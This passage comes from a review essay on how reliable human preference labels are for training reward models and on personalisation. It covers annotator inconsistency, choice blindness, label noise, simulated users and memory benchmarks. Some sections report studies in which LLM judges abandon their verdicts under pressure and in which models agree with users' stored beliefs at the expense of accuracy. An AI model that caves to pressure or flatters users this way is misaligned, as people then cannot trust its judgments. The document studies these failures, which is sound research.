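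The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The 25 non-attitudes make up 3.7% of the 683 cases, although nobody classified the other 92 inconsistent ones. The classification also depends heavily on content, because Ghafouri and colleagues treat an inconsistent rating as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude.

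They also report that the median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4%, which looks worse than 19.9%. Both figures can be correct if annotators with few repeated items were much less consistent than those with many, or if the median excludes annotators who had no inconsistencies. In either case, 56.4% is a poor guide to how often a typical rating is unstable.

A person can score the same responses differently over time and still prefer the same one. Suppose someone rates a short answer 80 and a long one 60, and a week later rates them 60 and 40. Both scores fell by 20 points, which counts as two inconsistencies, but the person preferred the short answer both times. PRISM participants also rated several responses side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored lower when it appeared next to a warmer one.

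Wording had a clearer effect in the researchers' second dataset, PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. These results all concern harm, and nobody has repeated the analysis for length or tone.

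### Choices that people do not recognise

Further evidence comes from choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the alternative. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice, and they had to explain why it was better. They could no longer see the two responses side by side. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

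| What the written explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response swapped in | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Wu interprets this as evidence that people construct preferences during annotation. But noticing a swap depends on remembering the text, which is different from having a reason to choose it. A person who picks the shorter answer nine times out of ten may forget its wording within seconds and accept the swap, while someone who picks at random may remember what they clicked and catch every swap. To find out whether a choice was arbitrary, an experimenter has to present the same pair again and see whether the person chooses the same response.

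Other details of the experiment weaken the inference. More than a third of the explanations described the response the person had really chosen, so the original choice still had an influence even when nobody objected. Nine participants never reported a swap during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed the swaps and assumed the website had made a mistake. The choices were also close for many people, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

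The result casts more doubt on written explanations. In a fifth of the swaps, people praised features of the response they had just rejected. Developers who ask annotators for their reasons, or train models on those reasons, may be getting plausible stories made up after the choice.

Wu also told 15 LLM judges that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, apparently because their own reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the verdict, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu explicitly pressed 13 models to reconsider, their median rate of giving in was 91.4%. These figures are not error rates for LLM judges in normal use, where nobody misreports a judge's choice or argues with it.

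### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment measured the potential damage from unreliable labels by training two small reward models on HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels reversed. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for one model and 32.6% for the other. Accuracy hardly changed, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

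The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. If a share p of correct labels favours the short answer and a share s of all labels is then reversed at random, the share that favours it becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5).

The short answer keeps the higher reward until half the labels are reversed at random, but the reward gap shrinks much sooner. When 95% of the original labels favour the short answer, the gap is 2.94. Reversing 16% of the labels lowers that share to 81% and roughly halves the gap, to 1.42. Halving every reward gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty weight β, so random errors of this size make training change the policy less, but in the same direction.

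In real training, however, reversing 10% of the labels led the smaller model to pick a different winner from the clean model on 11% of test pairs, although some of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Two models trained on the same clean labels would also differ on some pairs. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, which suggests that a reward model relies more on length when it has little else to learn from. With 50% reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

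Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu considers errors on close pairs more realistic, because people are less sure about them. But this test reversed every label in the group, and an annotator without a preference would reverse only about half, which does less harm.

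None of these corruption rates follows from the 91%, because the experiment made the swap after the person clicked. The label a developer would normally have stored was therefore the one the person intended.

### The form of the question

If annotators construct preferences while answering, the format of the question should affect their answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares two kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of responses. Some annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 7, and others saw both and picked one or called them equal. The researchers checked whether the response with the higher score was also the one picked. Different people worked on each format, so the comparison mixes the effect of the format with differences between annotators.

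Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided that problem by having their 33 annotators judge the same pairs in both formats at different times, with the items reshuffled.

| Ratings compared with direct choices | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the two formats | Different people | The same people |
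| Same verdict | 41% | 60% |
| A tie in one format only | 45% | 28% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14% | 12% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the formats disagreed on about 60% of comparisons, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, its judgments matched across formats in 42% of comparisons, about the same rate as people's.

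In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, two annotators who compared the same pair directly gave the same verdict 59% of the time. A single annotator's verdict changed between formats about as often as two annotators' verdicts differed. Outright contradictions were less common between formats (12%) than between annotators (19%).

Neither study asked anyone to repeat the same format, so some of the changes might have happened even if the format had stayed the same. When Bansal and colleagues had annotators score both responses while seeing them together, the results still disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs. Perhaps seeing the alternative matters more than the scale, because an answer may not seem long until a shorter one appears beside it. In one of their examples, annotators who compared the responses preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately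 marked the dense one down.

The format also affects which pairs look controversial. Dsouza and Kovatchev flagged pairs on which two annotators differed by three or four points, and the sets flagged in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on task design than on the item. That may go too far, because with only two annotators per pair, new annotations in the same format would also flag different pairs. Still, the result gives developers of distributional reward models a reason not to treat a measured split as a fixed property of the responses.

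The feedback format also affects evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on direct choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by direct choice, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement that users will notice.

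Interfaces can shift people's choices even when everyone shares the same goal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination, then had them compare pairs of short routes. One route can earn more points than the other but leave the vehicle in a worse position, so which route seems better depends on whether people add up the points so far or judge the quality of the driving.

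Showing participants one of these quantities on screen made their choices follow it more closely, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate it had a similar effect. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small but statistically significant effect with nine people per version. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

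These were routes in a game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction they manipulated mostly disappears when people compare single responses from a language model. We can therefore infer little about text from the sizes of the effects. The general point probably still applies, since people are likely to judge length differently when asked which answer is better written than when asked which one they would rather receive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a developer can design the interface so that people answer in the way the training method assumes. For style, this would make the labels more consistent, but partly because the developer would have decided in advance what people should look for.

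### What a retest can establish

The most direct evidence of stability is test-retest agreement, the share of pairs on which people make the same choice when shown the same pair again in the same format. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed research on language data and found that few studies report it. In their own experiments with four kinds of labelling task, annotators contradicted their earlier answers about 25% of the time.

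The best available figure for chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which reports 68% agreement between people's original choices and their choices three days later, based on 75 comparisons. This inconsistency limits how well any reward model could predict a single choice, even a model that knew everything about the person that stays the same over time.

Suppose a person picks their usual choice in a pair with probability q, which is at least 50%. They make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always predicts their usual choice is correct with probability q. Many mixtures of q values would produce 68% agreement, and the table shows the two extremes.

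| | The same error rate on every pair | Certainty on some pairs, coin flips on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the usual choice | 80% on all pairs | 100% on 36% of pairs, 50% on 64% |
| Same choice twice | 68% | 68% |
| Best possible accuracy | 80% | 68% |
| Same choice three times | 52% | 52% |
| Two choices each way out of four | 15% | 24% |

The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%. It is about 76% if the lasting part of people's preferences and the part that varies from day to day both follow bell curves centred on zero.

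The two extremes have very different consequences for training. If people make errors at the same rate on every pair, they have a preference about each one, and enough data would reveal it. A perfect model would still score only 80%, because 20% of the test labels would be wrong. If people instead choose at random on 64% of pairs, there is no preference to learn on those pairs, however much data the developer collects. Researchers would need at least four judgments per pair to distinguish these cases, because both predict the same results for two or three.

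With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 57% to 78%, so the limit on accuracy could be from 57% to 87%. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges show because the comparisons came from only ten people. Participants could also call the responses about the same, and changing from a slight preference to a tie appears to count as disagreement, which would understate how consistent people are. Remembering an earlier choice would make them look more consistent than they are.

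Agreement was 73.9% for choices that people had called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance in a sample this small. If the difference is real, developers can use the strength of a vote to help judge how far to trust it.

Real people's choices may not be predictable much beyond 70% or 80%, whereas simulated users can be perfectly consistent. This may help explain why personalised reward models often predicted only 60% to 70% of real people's choices, while some of them reached 90% or more with simulated users. The limit varies between datasets, though. One personalised model predicted 75.9% of choices on Chatbot Arena, so people must have been more predictable there than the lowest estimate would allow.

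### Are better noise models enough?

Developers could reply that they already know how to handle unreliable labels, because a Bradley-Terry model can include a reliability for each annotator, much like Dawid and Skene's weights, and a difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the strongest version of the standard view.

The reply holds for many constructed preferences. If someone picks the short answer on 75% of occasions, a reward gap of 1.1 accurately represents their weak preference for brevity. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible. They object that under a single measure of noise, a person with no preference, a person with a changeable preference and a person who misread the task appear to differ only in degree.

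When each annotator votes only once, an even split could come from firm but opposed tastes or from guessing, and even a very flexible noise model can't distinguish the two. Having each annotator judge the same comparison again would help, because people with firm preferences would repeat their choices, while people who guessed would do so only half the time.

Many choices by one person on different pairs can partly replace retesting that person on the same pair. If a model includes the relevant features and the person's choices still follow no pattern, the fitted weights will be small, which indicates that the person is inconsistent. But the weights will also be small if the person consistently prefers something the model has no feature for, such as humour.

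Noise models also can't remove a bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers caused by the question's wording. Better noise models are therefore probably sufficient when errors are random and some judgments are repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether discarding or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a trained reward model.

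### Person, context or occasion

A person's choices may be consistent for reasons other than their own taste. The context could have stayed the same, or the responses could have differed in quality in a way everyone would notice. PRISM is of limited use for separating these explanations because each prompt has only one annotator. If a participant favours brief answers, the cause may be their taste or the questions they happened to ask.

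*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that fills part of the gap. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 identified annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
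| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Researchers can separate an annotator's taste from the appeal of a particular answer by having many people judge the same responses. Zhang and colleagues also asked one model to write several deliberately different responses at once, because independent samples from current models tend to express similar values and give people with different values little reason to choose differently. In a test with an LLM judge, models trained on ordinary samples barely moved towards a target set of values, while models fine-tuned on the varied responses beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Similar responses can also distort a measure of stability, because even someone with a firm taste will seem to choose at random between two responses that hardly differ in style.

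Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features behind people's choices in seven datasets. Their method has three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data into a few simple components, finds 32 recurring ways in which paired responses differ. About four apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model describes each one in words, such as "uses emojis".
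3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices after allowing for length.

Some preferences conflicted across datasets. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, while the annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. On Arena, responses with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher than those without. The datasets differ in their participants, instructions, prompts and sources of responses, so these conflicts could reflect different people, or similar people in different situations.

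Comparisons within one dataset are more informative about individuals. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used a few of each annotator's choices to give that person their own weights on features that are a matter of taste, which improved predictions of the person's other choices. As noted earlier, a user's own history also predicts their choices 6 to 8 points better than other people's histories do. Some differences between people evidently last from one conversation to another. A developer can limit the adjustment to particular features, so that a user gets paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting answers that match their politics.

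It is less clear how long the preferences last, because Zhang and colleagues describe no planned repeats of the same pair by the same annotator. Community Alignment has several annotators per prompt, but it is better suited to studying values than style. Movva and colleagues found that its responses differ mainly in topic and content and have a fairly consistent style, while PRISM's differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer. However, PRISM has only one annotator per prompt.

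An experiment could separate person, context and occasion by having the same people judge the same pairs repeatedly:

1. Write pairs of responses that differ in one aspect of style, such as length, and have the same content.
2. Show every pair in two stated contexts, such as checking a fact on a phone and revising for an exam.
3. Have every participant judge every pair in both contexts on four separate days, with earlier choices hidden and the left and right positions varied.
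4. Give some participants ratings instead of choices, to measure the effect of the format.

For a given pair, the reward gap behind each choice can be modeled as an overall average plus four departures from it: the person's lasting taste, the context's effect on everyone, this person's particular reaction to the context, and the effect of the occasion. If these departures are independent, correlations between the gaps show how much each contributes. Choices record only the winner, not the size of the gap, so researchers would have to estimate the correlations with a statistical model. The values below are invented.

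| Two judgments of one pair | Correlation | What the judgments share |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same context, different days | 0.55 | Lasting taste, effect of the context, personal reaction to it |
| Same person, different contexts | 0.25 | Lasting taste |
| Different people, same context | 0.20 | Effect of the context on everybody |

With these values, lasting taste accounts for 25% of the variation and the shared effect of context for 20%. Personal reactions to context account for 55% − 25% − 20% = 10%, and the remaining 45% is specific to the occasion. A learned profile could capture the 25%, and a conditional reward model could capture the 20%. Capturing the 10% would require something like criteria written for each user and request. No reward model could predict the last 45% from lasting facts about the person and the context.

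Real values might show that any one of these methods is best, or that none helps much with style. With 200 people and 12 pairs, the main part of the experiment would need 19,200 judgments, about 8% of the number in Community Alignment.

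## Do people prefer the responses that personalisation produces?

A reward model can predict a user's choices without improving the answers that user receives. The choices may have been easy to predict, or the system may apply what it learned to requests where it isn't relevant. The most direct test is to show people personalised and ordinary answers without labels and let them choose. Few studies have done this, because recruiting users is expensive and a language model can imitate thousands of them cheaply. Personalisation looks much better in tests with imitated users than in tests with real ones.

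### Building simulated users

Researchers simulate users in two main ways. In persona prompting, they give a model a description, such as a retired teacher who likes plain language, and ask which response that person would prefer. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, instead built users out of existing reward models:

1. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading models answer each one.
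2. Ten reward models scored every response.
3. Each simulated user received ten random weights that sum to 1. The user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores.

These users disagree with each other more than prompted personas do. A majority of prompted personas preferred the same one of the eight responses on nearly 90% of the prompts, compared with about half of the prompts for these users. Researchers still simulate users this way, and *PAFO* (2026) tests its method on 100 of them.

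Tests with simulated users can overstate how well a method works, partly because a simulated user always picks the answer with the higher reward. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.7 on one reward model and 0.3 on another. A short answer scores 2 and −1 on the two models, and a long answer scores 1 and 3. The weighted rewards are 1.1 for the short answer and 1.6 for the long one, so the simulated user always picks the long one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with the same gap of 0.5 would pick it only 62% of the time. A method that recovered the weights exactly would therefore predict the simulated user's choice on this pair 100% of the time, but the person's choice only 62% of the time.

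The recipe also favours factor models such as LoRe, because they assume the same kind of weighted sum. Persona prompting is similarly circular, because one language model sets the persona's preferences and often another judges whether the response meets them.

Even when personalisation improves answers for simulated users, the improvement may have little to do with each user's preferences. Zollo and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B examples from each user's history before it answered a new prompt. The examples improved its answers even when they were the user's least favourite responses, mislabelled as favourites. The examples all came from stronger models, so Llama probably learned from them to write better answers in general.

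Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images whose artificial task still led to useful methods. They also checked the users' answers to opinion-survey questions, and the spread of answers was close to that of the US public. This makes the simulated population's variety more plausible, but it doesn't show that any one user chooses as a real person would.

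### How much users have to disagree

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Their version of PersonalLLM treats each of eight reward models as a user. The third dataset contains real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

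| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | How often each user matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, which was designed so that users disagree. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. Personalisation had little effect on the summaries, where nearly all the methods did about equally well.

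Dong and colleagues explain this by the "room for personalisation". This is the gap between how well a shared reward predicts a person's choices and how consistent that person is. The majority vote matches each Reddit annotator's choice at least 81% of the time, and some of the remaining choices must be mistakes. But the room may be larger than this suggests, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five annotators judged every pair, someone choosing at random would match the majority 69% of the time.

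Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers. Dong and colleagues took a model that was good at this and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. Its scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets but barely changed on the summaries. Liking simple explanations doesn't require worse judgment about safety, so at least for P-SOUPS the decline looks like a side effect of training on a narrow set of choices.

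The benefit was clearest for one simulated user in PersonalLLM who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly, while a separate one learned them well. Some real people may be like this user, but simulated data can't show how many.

### A benchmark of personal requirements

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions by different users, each with a list of what that user needed the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is correct if it ranks the first higher. The best score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. When it also received the user's list, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

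Most of the models in the main comparison received no information about the user, so their scores show how often one user's requirements match what people generally want, and the gap doesn't measure how well the models personalise. Ma and colleagues left out the profiles because ordinary reward models aren't trained to read them, and adding a raw profile made accuracy worse. When another model first turned the profile into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without a profile.

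The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. Human evaluators rated their helpfulness at 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen responses, and found similar gaps in factuality and relevance. The gap on the user's own requirements was much larger, at roughly 1.5 against 4.9, so the pairs do mainly test those requirements. But a reward model can judge some pairs correctly by recognising which response is better in general. It could also use differences in wording, since a simple classifier given only the frequencies of common function words identified the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time.

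The benchmark is a poor test of VPL and PAL, two of the methods that learn a profile from a user's past comparisons. It has one question per user, so the methods had no past comparisons to learn from. Ma and colleagues instead gave both methods a written description of the user, changed PAL to predict its weights from that text, and trained both on Chatbot Arena data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subject areas.

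| Method | Llama 8B, no profile | Llama 8B, profile | Llama 3B, no profile | Llama 3B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 59.2% | 61.1% | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| VPL | 64.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| PAL | 49.9% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 52.7% |

VPL was the best of these three methods with the larger base model, but the worst with the smaller one when no profiles were used. A profile raised PAL's accuracy by five points in one case and lowered it by six in the other. The low scores show that these adapted versions, trained on Arena users, did not carry over reliably to new users described in text. They don't show that VPL or PAL fails when it has a user's own comparisons. They are also limited evidence about style, because the requirements mostly concern what an answer should cover, such as how to raise a problem with a supervisor.

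Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark lead to better personalised answers. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.26 when each model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used to train a policy. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, neither can be distinguished from zero. The least accurate of the six ranked second in both tests. An LLM judge rated the answers, so the comparison doesn't show what the users would have thought of them.

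### Real conversations, stage by stage

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides personalisation into three stages and involves people in each. The system infers lasting facts and preferences from a user's conversations, decides which of them matter for a new request, and writes a response that uses them.

In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted statements about users from real chatbot conversations and from three synthetic datasets. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the statements from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. Over half of the doubtful statements were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. Others mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as crediting someone with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover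 letter. In a trial with 250 statements, a small classifier flagged those without enough support and the model revised them, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

In the second stage, annotators and five language models judged whether particular statements should affect the answers to particular requests. Each annotator considered about 20% of the 3,969 combinations relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. According to the annotators' majority vote, fewer than 40% of the models' selections were correct. One model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a basic factual question. The models agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), and much more than they agreed with the annotators (0.30). Checking one model's selections against another's would therefore have made them seem more accurate than they were.

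In the third stage, the models received only statements that the annotators had found relevant. The annotators then compared each personalised response with a generic one. They judged the personalised response better in 45.4% of cases and equal or worse in the other 54.6%. Average ratings were slightly above neutral for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and below neutral for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Personalisation made little difference on average, even after people had chosen the information to use.

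Those ratings came from the same three annotators, who were not the users themselves. An annotator might think a reference to someone's job was pointless when that person would have welcomed it, or might not notice that a remark was intrusive.

Reward models trained on the ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. This is partly because the annotators disagreed with each other, and their ratings had a correlation of just 0.325. If each rating combines a judgment that all annotators share with independent personal variation, a model that predicted the shared judgment perfectly would have a correlation of √0.325 = 0.57 with one annotator's ratings and 0.77 with the average of all three. Both figures are well above what the trained models achieved.

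Language models were also unreliable judges of personalisation. It made little difference to annotators whether a response openly mentioned something about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight models rated such responses higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower on the five-point scale. A policy trained on ratings from one of these judges could learn to mention or omit personal details without helping users.

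### People judging answers based on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had users judge responses to their own queries, rather than having annotators stand in for them. Its 87 participants supplied queries from their ChatGPT history, along with a profile and recent events from their lives. For each query, one model wrote a response using nine retrieved memories and another without any. Participants judged the responses without knowing which was which.

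The instructions for using memory came in three versions. The conservative version told the model to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary one to use them where relevant, and the aggressive one to use them whenever possible.

| Instructions and model | Preferred the response with memory | Preferred the response without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
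| Conservative, all models | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, all models | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive, all models | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

With 821 judgments spread over all the conditions, the three-point differences under conservative and ordinary instructions could easily be due to chance. The disadvantage under aggressive instructions is more convincing. The figure for ordinary instructions is also an average over models with very different results. People tended to prefer the responses with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses without it.

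Two queries illustrate how memory can help or hurt. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The model without memory had to ask what "them" meant, while the other had a note about a Spider-Man trilogy and recommended one film a night. The participant slightly preferred the second answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The model with memory scheduled the main session for noon because its notes said this person was most productive then. The participant strongly preferred the generic plan from the model without memory. Neither participant gave a reason, but only the first question was unclear without the model's notes.

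These results come from selected queries. For each participant, a language model screened 100 pairs of responses and picked the 15 in which memory had made the largest substantive difference. Many answers would change less in ordinary use, so the benefits and harms would probably both be smaller.

Automatic judges overestimated the value of memory here too. On 291 pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the response with memory 45.0% of the time. An LLM judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a standard reward model that could read the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. Even with written criteria, the LLM judge predicted only 59.6% of participants' choices correctly, slightly better than always picking the response without memory (55.0%).

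The study's own reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by participants it hadn't been trained on. It compares the two responses on 12 features and learns from people's choices how much weight to give each one. The number of headings and the length of the response had more weight than whether the memories were relevant. The model was correct 67.0% of the time using only the features unrelated to memory, and 62.5% using only the memory features. It applies the same weights to everyone, so its 72.8% accuracy is evidence that people have common standards for using memory, but doesn't measure how their tastes differ.

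### Trials that favour personalisation

Two trials with real people had clearly positive results. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants, balanced by gender and continent, to test FSPO, which writes answers based on a user's past choices. Participants first chose the response they preferred from each of several pairs. They then compared a personalised answer with an ordinary one, shown in random order, for each of 11 new questions.

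FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the starting model and 72.3% with a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the same dataset, so merely imitating the training responses can't explain the result. However, participants did not compare FSPO with a model that had received ordinary preference training without personal histories. Among simulated users, such training accounted for about two-thirds of FSPO's gain. If the same were true for people, the Bradley-Terry model implies that FSPO would beat the ordinarily trained model about 56% of the time, which would be a real but modest benefit.

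In the other trial, 28 volunteers compared PReF's personalised responses with GPT-4o's and preferred PReF's 67% of the time. Neither that trial nor FSPO's included a comparison with answers personalised for someone else.

In both trials, the models learned from choices between responses, whereas in the memory study the model was given facts about the user. This may partly explain why the trials had better results, though the baselines also differed. The memory study compared the same model with and without access to memory and the accompanying instructions, which is a stricter comparison than one between a trained model and an untrained one. FSPO's questions resembled requests for recommendations, such as travel advice, so participants may have preferred the responses more for their suggestions than for their style.

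Singh and colleagues tested style more directly with simulated users. In one test, the model explained topics such as how beaches form to users at five levels of education. FSPO beat the starting model in 97.8% of comparisons. When the starting model's prompt included a few of the user's past choices, it beat its own default answers in 92.4% of comparisons, so it could already adjust its explanations without special training. Another test used film and book reviews, and users differed in whether they wanted concise or detailed writing and a positive or negative tone. FSPO won 80.4% of comparisons in this test when given eight of a user's past choices.

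Explicit style requests ought to be easier still, because the system doesn't have to infer anything. Janus and most of the models in CUPID wrote suitable answers once they were told what an invented user wanted. But a real person who asks for brevity may find that the short answer leaves out something they needed. None of these trials with real people asked participants to state a style and then choose between answers that did and didn't follow it.

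Other evidence suggests that people have a lot to gain from personalisation. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations that were negative or close to zero. With Elo ratings, which adjust a model's score after each comparison, the average was 0.43. If both figures describe the same people, the results depend heavily on the method of calculation, as one would expect when each person has cast few votes. A ranking based on a few votes would correlate poorly with the overall one even if everyone had the same taste. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the difference from the overall ranking is stable.

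### Learning a preference and misapplying it

Errors in what a system learns about users are part of the problem, as the overgeneralisations from real conversations show. But the memory study found that people's preference for answers with memory fell from 43.3% to 34.6% when the instructions became more aggressive. The system's information about the users came from the same source throughout, so the drop was probably due to how it applied that information.

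*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for misapplied personalisation using 1,700 cases based on 20 people's long conversations. The tests check for irrelevant personal references, near-identical answers to different questions, and agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Adding memory reduced overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Without memory, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding personal references on questions unrelated to the user's interests. It scored 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with the most intrusive memory system.

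A model without memories has nothing personal to bring up, so its near-perfect score on those questions is almost guaranteed. Comparing memory systems is more informative. MemOS was much better than simple retrieval at answering questions about past conversations (77.9 against 48.7) but did worse on OP-Bench (41.9 against 56.0). The systems often retrieved memories when none was relevant, and the models' attention to the retrieved text was more than twice their attention to the user's question, after allowing for length. A system that recalls more can therefore give worse answers if it has no good way to ignore irrelevant memories.

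*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 models and found higher failure rates. The median failure rate was 53% in cases where memories from one area of life could improperly affect answers about another, and 97% in cases designed to invite unwarranted agreement with a user's stored beliefs. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and kept those that also made other models fail. The benchmark also includes 100 cases in which memory should help, and success on these was only weakly related to avoiding the failures. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

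A simple calculation shows how much selection matters. Suppose that using a relevant detail improves an answer by 1 and using an irrelevant one worsens it by 1. In the second stage of the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators considered 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's selections relevant, so each detail it used would make the answer worse by 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 on average. After reinforcement learning on the annotators' judgments, a much smaller model reached 61%, for an average gain of 0.22. The gain from a relevant detail is probably smaller than the calculation assumes, since responses based only on relevant details were, on average, hardly better than generic ones.

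### Do style preferences transfer better than personal facts?

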